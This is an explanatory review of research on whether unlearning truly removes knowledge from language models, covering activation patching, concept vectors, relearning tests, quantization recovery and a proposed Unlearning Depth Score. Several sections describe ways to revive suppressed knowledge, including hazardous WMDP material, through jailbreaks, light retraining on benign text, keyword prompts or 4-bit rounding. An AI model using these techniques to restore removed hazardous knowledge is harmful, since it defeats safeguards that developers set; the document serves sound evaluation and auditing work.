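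They used Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, ten well-known concepts for each model, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games, and two unlearning methods. One was a form of gradient difference. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a substitute answer to its original one. The recovery score compares the models' raw word scores over the next 30 tokens:

recovery = 1 − (error of the restored model) / (error of the unlearned model)

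Both errors are mean squared differences from the original model. If the unlearned model's error is 10 and restoring a component reduces it to 2, the recovery is 0.8. The researchers restored five neighbouring layers at a time. In a stricter version, they also stopped the other two kinds of component from changing in response.

| Restored component | Recovery, first version | Recovery, stricter version |
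|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 at every layer | Very small |
| Attention outputs | Above 0.4 in the deepest layers | At most about 0.08 (Llama) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
| MLP coefficients in the last layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |

Attention seems to matter mostly because it affects the coefficients that later MLP layers compute. The coefficients in the last two or three layers account for most of the change in behaviour.

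The 0.8 shows that the last layers' value vectors can still express the answer, but not that the unlearned model could produce it without the copied coefficients. Coefficients depend on the residual stream, so the original model's last-layer coefficients on a Harry Potter question reflect what its earlier layers have computed. Copying thousands of them into the unlearned model supplies a nearly finished answer. A model that had never read about Harry Potter might also do well if given the same coefficients. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), which builds a score from this kind of patching, includes a retrained reference in its set-up.

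*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also found that the change comes late. It compared a model's hidden states on the same inputs before and after unlearning. They stayed almost the same through the first two-thirds of the layers and then diverged sharply. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that unlearning mainly alters the directions in which hidden states vary most and leaves the minor ones unchanged. Both results are observational, so they can't show which of the unchanged parts would help bring an answer back.

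### Value vectors tied to one concept

ConceptVectors, a benchmark from Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, follows individual value vectors instead of whole layers. The figures below come from its 2024 preprint, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. The researchers found the vectors in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, which have about 352,000 value vectors each, in three steps:

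1. They applied the logit lens to each value vector and dropped the 30% with the weakest scores in each layer.
2. GPT-4 rated how clearly the top 200 words for each remaining vector pointed to one concept, and the researchers chose from the best by hand.
3. They added random noise to each chosen vector. They kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed substantially while its answers about five other concepts stayed similar.

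This left 285 vectors. One in layer 20 of Llama promotes "Hog", "Herm", "wand" and other tokens related to Harry Potter. The noise test eliminated 19% of the hand-picked vectors in Llama and 27% in OLMo, so the model doesn't always rely on a vector with a readable theme.

The researchers then unlearned each concept and checked what had happened to its vector. The table gives some of the results for Llama. "Top words kept" is the number of words on both the old and new lists divided by the number on at least one of them. The last two columns use BLEU, a measure of word overlap, to compare the model's answers before and after unlearning.

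| Method | Top words kept | Cosine similarity to old vector | Answer overlap, target concept | Answer overlap, other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
| The same, training only the value vectors | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
| MEMIT with "dummy" as the new answer | 0.725 | 0.924 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
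| Needle, which damages the concept's vector directly | 0.022 | 0.179 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

Gradient training changed the answers a great deal but hardly changed the concept vectors. This was true even in the third row's experiment, where training could change only value vectors, so changes to those vectors must have produced the whole effect. Tiny changes to many vectors can evidently add up to a large change in the output. A similarity of 0.999 therefore doesn't show that unlearning left the knowledge in the value vectors and changed some other part of the model to stop retrieving it. The Harry Potter vector is still there, though, and something might activate it again.

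Needle, an oracle method like OracleGrad, adds noise to the concept's vector and then runs gradient ascent on that vector alone. This changed less than 0.001% of the model's parameters but cut the overlap on the target concept to 0.462, so the vector clearly affects the model's answers about that concept. However, the overlap on other concepts fell nearly as far, to 0.534. The model also kept part of its original answers about the target, so other weights must hold some of the knowledge, even though the benchmark includes only concepts for which one vector makes a large difference.

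The case for erasing the vector is stronger when someone is trying to extract the knowledge. For ten Llama concepts, the researchers added jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. With Needle set to keep an overlap of 0.7 to 0.8 on other concepts, the overlap on the target concept stayed at or below 0.05. Fine-tuned models that preserved other concepts equally well had a target overlap more than 0.4 higher.

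Hong, Yu and colleagues also measured the concept vectors' coefficients, which averaged 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. Two custom jailbreaks raised the averages for the unlearned models to about 3.1 and 2.1. They take this as evidence that jailbreaks reactivate suppressed knowledge, but the same prompts raised the original model's coefficient to between 3.3 and 3.6, so the increase isn't specific to unlearned models. Asking in a language with little training data lowered the coefficients in all three models. The drop from 2.50 to 2.14 after gradient difference looks too small to explain the lost answers by itself, which fits the earlier evidence that most of the change happens in later layers.

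### Which words in the question still matter

Someone without access to the weights can run a similar experiment on the prompt. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, introduced unPact, which removes one token of a question at a time and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes:

contribution of token i = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question without token i)

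For longer answers, the method averages over the answer's tokens. The question tokens that contribute most count as its keywords. The researchers compared keywords before and after unlearning with six methods, using questions about BBC news, the Harry Potter books and hazardous biology.

On the news questions that a model still answered correctly after unlearning, its keywords were close to the original ones 69.6% of the time, compared with 35.4% on those it now got wrong. The gap was smaller for the books (49.6% and 28.2%) and smallest for biology (24.3% and 18.0%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on the words that support the right answer. But unPact finds the keywords for whatever answer the model gives, and different words would support a different answer, so the shift in focus could be a result of the wrong answer rather than its cause.

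Their second experiment avoids this problem because it tries to restore the answer. They found the keywords that had supported the correct answer in the original model and added an instruction to focus on some of them. In one example, telling the model to focus on "How" and "Northern" restored the correct answer. Adding such instructions recovered 51.2% of the forgotten answers on news, 30.7% on books and 54.4% on biology. Sampling repeatedly from the same models without the instruction recovered 33.8%, 15.3% and 31.3%, respectively.

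The biology result is the least convincing, because those questions have four options and the researchers tried many combinations of keywords. Three independent random guesses would include the right option 58% of the time. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the news questions, where the model has to produce the answer itself. The experiment never changes the unlearned weights, so it is good evidence that many of the forgotten news answers were still in the model, though it can't show where they were.

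### Halfway between two models

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, blended all of a model's original weights with the unlearned ones, as Lee and colleagues had done, testing 16 evenly spaced mixtures. The blended models behaved like the original through much of the shift toward the unlearned weights, then quickly began to forget. On MUSE, verbatim copying fell before the ability to answer questions about the same text. Cheng and Amiri describe this as "first suppress, then unlearn".

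The blended models lie on a straight line between two finished models, which needn't be the route that training took, so they may not show the sequence of events that the name suggests. The order may also depend partly on the measures. A model has many chances to go wrong in a long passage, and one early mistake can throw off the rest, while the same amount of damage can still leave it able to give a short answer correctly. The experiment changes the weights but measures only outputs, so it can't show whether the knowledge is gone at the far end of the line.

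Another test blended the weights of unlearned models with those of retrained ones. Earlier research suggests that if two models work in similar ways, such blends should also perform well. For most unlearning methods, forgetting changed unevenly as the blend shifted from one model to the other, and only NPO showed a smooth change. By this indirect measure, most methods reach a low score through a different mechanism from retraining.

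Cheng and Amiri also trained curved paths between pairs of models unlearned with the same method but different random seeds. Along one such path for RMU, the scores for copying and question answering hardly changed, but MUSE's privacy score swung between about −100 and +100. An auditor who tests one model on only the first two measures could therefore learn very little about how much it leaks.

### A network with sixteen features

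Nobody knows exactly how a large model represents a fact, so Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built a network in which every feature is known. It compresses 16 numbers into four, then tries to reconstruct the original 16. Four dimensions are too few for each feature to have its own, so some features have to share. In the main experiment, features A and B point in opposite directions along the same line.

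A simplified version with one hidden value shows how suppression can work. Let the hidden value be h = x_B − x_A, where both features lie between 0 and 1. The output for B is h + b, or zero if that is negative. When the bias b is 0, an input with x_B = 0.6 and x_A = 0 gives an output of 0.6. If training lowers b to −1, the output is zero for every input, but h still contains the same information. Setting b back to 0 restores the output of 0.6.

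The researchers trained 100 such networks to stop reporting B while keeping the compression step fixed. The AUROC for detecting B from their output was then 0.505, about chance level. Restoring the one bias raised it to 0.815, a partial recovery. At a threshold that gave 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

They also tried ignoring the minus sign on B's suppressed score, which looks like recovery but isn't. In the simplified version, an input with only B at 0.6 gives |0.6 − 1| = 0.4, while one with only A at 0.6 gives |−0.6 − 1| = 1.6. The output for B rises, but it rises more when B is absent. In the real networks, this change gave an AUROC of 0.159, well below chance. A test that only makes a forgotten answer more likely can mislead in the same way, unless the tester also tries questions for which that answer is wrong.

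Keeping the compression step fixed guarantees that the information survives there, so experiments that let the step change are more informative. When it trained as fast as the rest of the network, restoring the bias had no effect (0.501). A linear probe's score on the hidden numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511, but a more flexible classifier based on decision trees still detected B with an AUROC of 0.722. Adding a little noise to the hidden numbers reduced that to 0.502, so the remaining signal was faint.

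In a further experiment, Samanta and colleagues removed the loss on B's own output and trained only the other 15 outputs. B's direction still shrank in length from 0.2 to 0.0025. B is independent of the other features, so it only adds interference to their reconstructions, and training removes that interference. When the researchers set B to zero in the inputs, its direction kept its full length.

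These interventions are exact, but they support only limited claims about language models. They prove that a usable signal can remain when the output doesn't show it, and that a linear probe can fail to find such a signal. They don't show how often either happens in a large model, and the researchers say the study doesn't establish that language models follow the same dynamics. Most language-model unlearning trains many layers, which is closer to the experiment in which the simple repair failed. If the comparison holds at all, it is a reason not to assume that a forgotten fact always survives in full when the output changes.

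### Hidden features in image classifiers

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made image classifiers forget whole classes, such as aeroplanes. They then froze the hidden features and trained a linear probe on all the classes, including the forgotten one. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class for the image sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Model | Model's own output, CIFAR-10 | Linear probe, CIFAR-10 | Linear probe, CIFAR-100 |
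|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77.4% | 85.2% |
| Trained on random labels for the class | 0% | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained classes | 0% | 67.1% | 67.2% |

In the third row, the model never names the forgotten class, but a probe identifies it 92.5% of the time. The probe also reaches 77.4% on the reference, a model retrained without any examples of the class. Features that distinguish birds from lorries also help to distinguish aeroplanes, and the probe's own training supplies the missing label. Only the 15-point difference suggests that unlearning suppressed some information about the class without removing it. Probe accuracy after gradient ascent is below the reference on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 none of the seven unlearning methods exceeds the reference when the model forgets a single class.

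Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reference keeps these features, but they want unlearning to do better than retraining, which is a stricter aim than the standard definition of unlearning. Their method ties each class's output weights to its average hidden features. In the best case, it reduced the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.2%, but the model itself then classified the forgotten class correctly 12.9% of the time instead of never.

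They observed that after unlearning, the output weights for the forgotten class no longer lined up with its average features, while those for the other classes mostly did. They then ran the unlearning methods on the final layer alone. With gradient ascent, this gave 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 93.1% on the others, compared with 0% and 92.9% when they trained the whole network. Training only the final layer can't change the hidden features, so an auditor can't tell from these scores whether training the whole network changed them.

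This mechanism is unlikely to carry over directly to language models. A classifier uses its output weights for "aeroplane" only to recognise aeroplanes, so unlearning can change their direction with little other effect. A language model uses its output vector for "Porto" in every sentence about the city, so unlearning can't change that vector's direction just to protect one novelist. Hong, Zou and colleagues found that the output matrix hardly moved during unlearning, with a cosine similarity above 0.999. The late MLP coefficients are a more plausible counterpart, because they can depend on whom the question is about.

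*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the general argument for language models. It separates the backbone, which produces the hidden states, from the decoder, which produces the output. Changing the decoder can leave very little information visible in the output, but the information in the hidden states has a lower bound that depends only on the backbone. A developer therefore can't erase a fact by changing only the decoder, though most unlearning methods change the backbone as well.

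Comparing against a retrained model matters at least as much for a language model as for a classifier. Suppose a probe decodes "Porto" from the unlearned model's hidden states. If the novelist has a Portuguese surname and writes about the Douro, which runs through Porto, the same probe might decode "Porto" from a model that was never trained on the novelist's birthplace.

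## Tests that try to bring the knowledge back

In a relearning test, the tester trains the model a little further and checks whether the forgotten answers return. Unlike a probe, which only reads the model's hidden states, this test changes the model, so a returned answer may come from the new training rather than from knowledge the model had kept. For example, after training on the sentence "The novelist was born in Porto", a model will answer "Porto" whether or not it held the fact before.

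### Telling revival from fresh learning

One way to meet this objection is to train the model on some of the forgotten facts and ask about others, as Guo and colleagues did with their athletes. A model can't learn the novelist's birth city from the birth cities of eighty other writers. LACUNA's retraining test used other people's details for the same reason.

The other way is to give the same extra training to a model that never learned the facts. Any gain in that model is fresh learning, so only a larger gain in the unlearned model counts as revival. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) did this with TOFU's fictitious authors and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores below are higher when the model needs less of an answer to complete the rest.

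| Model | Before extra training | After training on retained data | After training on retained and forgotten data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |

In the last column, the reference gained 0.007 and the RMU model gained 0.637, so fresh learning accounts for about 1% of RMU's gain. The tests in the middle column used no forgotten data. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) found the same in image classifiers. Training on retained images alone raised accuracy on the forgotten ones from about 50% to nearly 100%, while a retrained model stayed at 50%.

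A model can copy the reference's outputs and still fail this comparison. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages. When they then trained both models on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster than the reference did. A randomly initialised network that had learned to imitate the same reference was about as slow as the reference itself, so the imitator's advantage must have come from its old weights. Most definitions of approximate unlearning for language models compare outputs, so this model would satisfy them.

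### Asking about facts the tester left out

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) starts from a strict definition of removal. If unlearning removed the answer to a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, the final weights should not depend on which year is correct. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the unlearned weights, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

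Nobody can compute that quantity for a language model, so they estimate it with a relearning test. They made Llama 3 8B forget the dates of twentieth-century events, several categories of general knowledge, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions filtered out. The methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Each test retrained the model on 628 facts and asked about 157 others. Unlearning used plain sentences and retraining used multiple-choice questions, so that the result wouldn't depend on one format. The measure was

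recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

Among models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained material, the rate was at least 88% for every method and all three kinds of pretrained fact.

The recovery rate does not account for guessing. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, a model that knows nothing would score 25% and have a recovery rate of 42%. At a recovery rate of 88%, the unlearned model would score 52.8%, which is about four-fifths of the original's lead over guessing. Multiple-choice scores can also overstate recovery in other ways. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum study of WMDP, suggests from a closer reading of the answers that only 40–47% of the recovered ones were genuine. The rest came with contradictory reasoning or broken text.

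There is also no version of Llama 3 that never read about the events, so for pretrained facts the test relies on the facts being independent of one another. For a fourth dataset, of random birth years for invented people, Deeb and Roger could use a model that had never learned the facts as a control. It reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the retraining. Unlearning worked much better on this dataset. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, which is close to guessing if the original model knew nearly all the answers. An early version of the dataset gave some names two different birthdays, and the facts then seemed recoverable. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, explains that they no longer were after the correction.

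So facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, which would make benchmarks such as TOFU too easy for unlearning methods. But the TOFU results above show that added facts can also come back, at least with other methods and relearning data.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can find knowledge known to be present. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, though the early layers hadn't changed. Retraining on other birthdays brought it back up to 83%.

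### Relearning from text that lacks the answer

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, asked how little a tester needs to know to recover unlearned knowledge. In one experiment, they took a model that had unlearned ten TOFU authors and retrained it on questions that never mentioned a particular book by each author. After light unlearning, the model named the missing book more than 70% of the time, though heavier unlearning made recovery harder. In another experiment, retraining on text about other Harry Potter characters brought back the name "Hermione Granger", which they had kept out of that text.

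They also retrained models unlearned on WMDP, using general public information that didn't answer the test questions. GPT-4 graded the models' free-form answers from 1 to 10, and the average was 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning. This is weaker evidence than a recovered book title. Gradient ascent tends to wreck a model's writing and further training on ordinary prose repairs it, so the grades may have risen partly because the answers were fluent and on the right subject. Training a model that had never learned the material on the same text would have shown how much of the rise to discount.

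A toy experiment suggests that relearning works better when the unlearned text repeated the information more often. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared side by side, then unlearned the lists until the model stopped producing the pair. They then retrained it on fragments that stopped at "Anthony". The model completed the pair every time if the original lists had contained seven copies of it, 97% of the time with five copies, 23% with three, and never with one. If real facts behave similarly, a birth city reported in forty newspapers would be much easier to revive than one reported on a single web page.

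### Shared sentences instead of shared subjects

The retraining text in these experiments resembles the forgotten text in subject and often in wording. BLUR, an earlier benchmark, reported that retraining on text closer in subject to the forgotten text revives more of the knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) notes that BLUR's retraining sets differed in size, so some models received more training steps. When the models were compared over the same number of steps, using each one's best score at any step, most of the advantage disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, even the Latin filler text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

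A further experiment separated the effect of subject from that of wording. The model was made to unlearn the full names of ten TOFU authors. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about different authors' full names, phrased the same way as the test questions. In one comparison, 23 steps of retraining on the similarly worded set brought back 80% of the names, while 47 steps on the set about the same authors brought back none. In a Harry Potter version, retraining on the on-topic text had little effect, even though the text contained answers to five of the ten test questions.

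Yoon and colleagues explain why retraining on other authors' names can bring back a forgotten one. Answers in TOFU begin with stock phrases like "The full name of the author born in Kuwait City is" and give the name only at the end. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every word in the answer, but it mostly suppresses the stock phrase, which recurs across authors. Retraining on other authors' names restores the phrase, and the model then completes it with the forgotten name.

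To test this explanation directly, the researchers supplied the opening of the answer and let the unlearned model continue. Without any retraining, the model gave the correct name about 90% of the time, so most of the apparent forgetting was a failure to start the answer.

This changes the explanation of why relearning works, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that the names survived, because the retraining text never contained them. It also suggests paraphrasing the questions in the forget set before unlearning. When the researchers did this, supplying the opening recovered 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none after more steps. Retraining on similarly worded questions also recovered none after 50 steps. TOFU's questions are unusually formulaic, so the gain could be smaller on ordinary text.

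### Recovery by compression alone

Developers often quantise a model before releasing it, rounding its weights so that each takes up fewer bits. Rounding cannot teach the model anything, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that it brings back much of what unlearning had suppressed. With unlearning methods that also protect the knowledge a model should keep, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, which rose to 83% after rounding to 4 bits. The table shows verbatim copying from the Harry Potter books.

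| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original's predictions on retained text | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with training on retained text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |

At full precision, the model in the third row is almost indistinguishable from the reference. Rounding makes them easier to tell apart because it brings back the removed knowledge in that model, while the reference has none to bring back.

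The explanation lies in how little unlearning moves the weights. With N bits, rounding replaces a weight w by

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 200. The step Δ is then 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33, the change is lost at 4 bits because both values round to 25, but it survives at 8 bits, where they round to about 29.7 and 32.8. A shift of 3 changes the 4-bit value of only about 12% of weights (3/25). Unlearning runs deliberately keep their changes small to protect the rest of the model. MUSE used a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the original training of Llama 3 8B.

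If small weight changes are the cause, larger ones should survive rounding. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the modules with the largest gradients on the forget set. Copying after 4-bit rounding then fell from 66.0 to zero for the NPO model, but its score on retained knowledge fell from 57.0 to 46.1 at full precision.

*Reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, a forum replication, also found that 8-bit rounding changes little. At 4 bits, the probability of forgotten answers rose from 0.067 to 0.649 for RMU, but only from 0.088 to 0.210 for SimNPO. An auditor who tests only the full-precision model can therefore miss knowledge that reappears in the compressed version people download.

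### Reversible and irreversible damage

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting by whether relearning reverses it and whether retained knowledge also suffers. They used gradient ascent to carry out a hundred consecutive deletion requests on a 6-billion-parameter model. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 16.8% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 14.4% on the retain set. Retraining on the forget set restored them to 80.8% and 65.2%. The recovery on the forget set is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived, since the researchers had just taught it again. But they hadn't retrained the model on the retain set, so unlearning must have largely suppressed that knowledge rather than erased it.

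At ten times the learning rate, both accuracies fell to zero, and the same retraining raised them only to about 2%. The forgetting was irreversible because the higher rate had ruined the model.

Developers want irreversible forgetting that leaves everything else intact. This never occurred in the main experiments, where retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Gradient difference restricted to influential weights came closest, with accuracy on the forget set falling to 37.8% and recovering only to 46.9%. However, this retraining used only retained data, which made the test easier to pass, and the unlearning had already lowered performance on the retain set by almost ten points. Xu and colleagues call the result "seemingly irreversible".

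### What the outcomes establish

If a model recovers facts after retraining on text that doesn't reveal them, and a model that was never taught those facts can't do so after the same retraining, the first model's weights still held information about the facts. This refutes a claim that the facts are gone, but not the narrower claim that one web page no longer influences the model.

A failed attempt establishes much less, because the tester may only have chosen the wrong data. In the 3-billion-parameter version of the TOFU experiment, the RMU model scored 0.123 after training on retained data and 0.139 after training on forgotten data, not far above the reference. After training on both together, it scored 0.755. The training settings also matter. Deeb and Roger tried a wider range than usual on a model built to resist harmful fine-tuning, and they recovered as much as from the original. They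 also expect their test to miss knowledge if a model hides each fact separately, since uncovering one fact would then not uncover the others.

### Training designed to resist relearning

The best results by 2026 are much better than the early ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change along the directions in which hidden states vary most. Its method removes those directions from the unlearning loss, so training has to act on the others. In a version of Deeb and Roger's test on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.6%. Relearning raised an ordinary RMU model's score from 28.7% to 54.6%, but raised the best new model's score only from 25.9% to 31.6%. The new model also kept almost all of its general knowledge. Much of the improvement came from an earlier technique that the new method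 builds on. With that technique alone, the model scored 37.2% after relearning. The researchers didn't test whether compression or jailbreaks would bring the knowledge back.

Zeroing weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set also works, but it reduces the model's general usefulness more. In the 1-billion-parameter TOFU test, Chen and colleagues' strongest reported setting scored 0.104 after training on both kinds of data, compared with 0.071 for the reference. Before that training, its general usefulness was 0.384, compared with 0.596 for the reference.

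Lee and colleagues turned their imitation experiment into a method. They unlearn a model, add noise to a copy of its weights, and train the copy to imitate the unlearned model. Adding more noise removes more of the old weights, but the copy then needs more training. At the strongest setting, the copy resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, and took 60–80% of the computation. That comparison comes from small models trained on synthetic arithmetic and on the two languages. For a large model, even 60% of the computation needed for retraining would be too much for most deletion requests.

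## Measuring the knowledge that remains inside a model

A relearning test changes the model it examines, and its result depends on which text the tester picks. Reading hidden states avoids both problems, but most of the studies described so far diagnosed particular models and did not produce a number that a developer could use to compare any two. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, May 2026) proposes the Unlearning Depth Score for this purpose. The score runs from 0, for a model that still holds the knowledge in full, to 1, for a model that holds no more of it than a retrained reference.

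### Patching from one model into another

The score relies on cross-model activation patching, which runs two models on the same text and copies a hidden state from one into the same place in the other. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced it in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) to find out why training Llama 7B on arithmetic had also made it better at tracking which object was in which box, raising its accuracy from 66% to 82%. They took the outputs of the attention heads that fetch the object's name in the fine-tuned model and copied them into the original, which then did as well as the fine-tuned model.

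That result also showed that the original model could decode the other model's activations. Any audit based on patching requires this, and fine-tuning could have prevented it by changing how the model encodes information.

Hong, Zou and colleagues copied parts of the original model into the unlearned one, but those parts could themselves supply the answer. Lee, Kim and Jo instead copy a hidden state from the unlearned model into the original, which can still produce the answer. The original model keeps predicting the answer if the copied state still carries it, and its prediction gets worse if not.

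### Two stages and a ratio

The method needs the retrained reference, the unlearned model and the full model, which was trained on all the data. It scores only the words that state the fact, such as "Porto" in "The novelist was born in Porto". Each model is given the question and the correct answer up to that point, so nobody has to judge generated text. Let s_t be the log-probability that the full model assigns to token t of the fact, and let T be the number of tokens in the fact.

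In the first stage, the researchers copy the reference's residual stream at layer ℓ into the full model, at the positions where it predicts those tokens. The full model's remaining layers then run as usual and give new log-probabilities s_t^ref(ℓ). The average drop is

Δ_ref(ℓ) = (1/T) Σₜ [s_t − s_t^ref(ℓ)]

A large drop means the full model's state at this layer contains information about the answer that the reference's state lacks. The second stage repeats the procedure with the unlearned model's states to compute Δ_unl(ℓ).

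Small drops may be noise, so the score uses only layers where Δ_ref(ℓ) is above 0.05, which corresponds to a fall of about 5% in the token's probability. These are the knowledge-encoding layers. On TOFU's fictitious authors, an average of 10.9 of a small Llama model's 16 layers qualify, and the six questions out of 400 that have no such layer drop out of the score. For each remaining layer, the layer erasure ratio is

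LER(ℓ) = Δ_unl(ℓ) / Δ_ref(ℓ)

with negative values set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The score for one question is the average of these ratios, weighted by how much each layer mattered in the first stage:

UDS = Σ Δ_ref(ℓ)·LER(ℓ) / Σ Δ_ref(ℓ)

Both sums run over the knowledge-encoding layers, and the model's score is the mean over all questions.

To check the scale, the researchers scored models trained without 10% or 50% of the forget set. The 1-billion-parameter models scored 0.153 with 10% left out and 0.496 with 50% left out, and the 8-billion-parameter models scored 0.101 and 0.455. So the score roughly follows the share of facts a model is missing.

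### One answer, layer by layer

In one published example, a fictitious author writes "historical fiction". The unlearned model was trained with a preference loss that favours "I don't know" over the original answer. The table compares patching with a version of the logit lens that uses the same formulas, except that each drop is the difference in log-probability when the full model's output layer is applied directly to the hidden state.

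| Layer | Patching, reference | Patching, unlearned | Patching, ratio | Lens, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | below 0.05 | – | – | 0.667 |
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

Multiplying each patching ratio by its weight gives back the unlearned model's drop, apart from the negative one, which counts as zero. The weighted average over these layers is therefore

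(0 + 0.039 + 0.088 + 0.299 + 0.436) / (0.053 + 0.346 + 0.838 + 1.299 + 1.713) = 0.862 / 4.249 ≈ 0.20

The published score is 0.209, because the table omits some of the layers. The logit lens gives 0.801 for the same answer.

At layers 7 to 13, the output layer decodes no more of the answer from the unlearned model's states than from the reference model's. But the full model's later layers recover most of the answer from those same unlearned states. Lee, Kim and Jo explain that unlearning shifted the representation into a form that the later layers can decode but the fixed output layer can't.

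The early layers carry little weight, probably because the full model still has its own states at other positions, such as the author's name, and can retrieve the answer from them again. Layer 15 is the last layer, so the copied state goes straight to the output, which is why both methods give the same ratio there. That layer supplies about 40% of the weight in the table, so much of this "internal" score measures the model's output once it has the opening of the answer. The unlearned model does badly on that part too, much like the models that named TOFU's authors as soon as Yoon and colleagues supplied the first words.

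### Twenty metrics on the same models

Lee, Kim and Jo then compared their score with 19 others, using 1-billion-parameter Llama models and the TOFU benchmark. Twelve of the others came from an earlier comparison by Dorna and colleagues, in which extraction strength ranked first overall. Extraction strength is the share of an answer that a model can complete when given the rest.

The first test used that study's 30 models with the target knowledge and 30 without it. The models with the knowledge were trained on the facts in varied forms, including biographies and paraphrased questions, and the others were trained on similar text without the facts. The Unlearning Depth Score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.971.

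The second test measured how stable each metric was on 150 models unlearned with eight methods. The researchers rounded the models' weights to 4 bits, and separately trained the models on the forget set for one pass. If a metric is m before rounding and m′ afterwards, with higher values meaning more knowledge, its stability is

Q = 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|)

After relearning, the unlearned model's metric changes by c_u and the reference's by c_r, and the stability is

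R = 1 − |c_u − c_r| / (|c_u| + |c_r|)

If a metric rises by 0.20 for the unlearned model and by 0.05 for the reference, R is 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.4. The test covers only models that kept at least 80% of their general usefulness and that the metric had classed as unlearned, so a sudden rise suggests that the classification was wrong. Dorna and colleagues had penalised only excessive rises, so their formula did not penalise a metric that fell because rounding had damaged the model's writing.

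The overall result is the harmonic mean of the AUROC and the combined stability, so it is low if either is low. The table shows eight of the 20 metrics.

| Metric | AUROC | Stability, rounding | Stability, relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
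| Probability of paraphrased answers | 0.707 | 0.853 | 0.899 | 0.782 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 | 0.716 |
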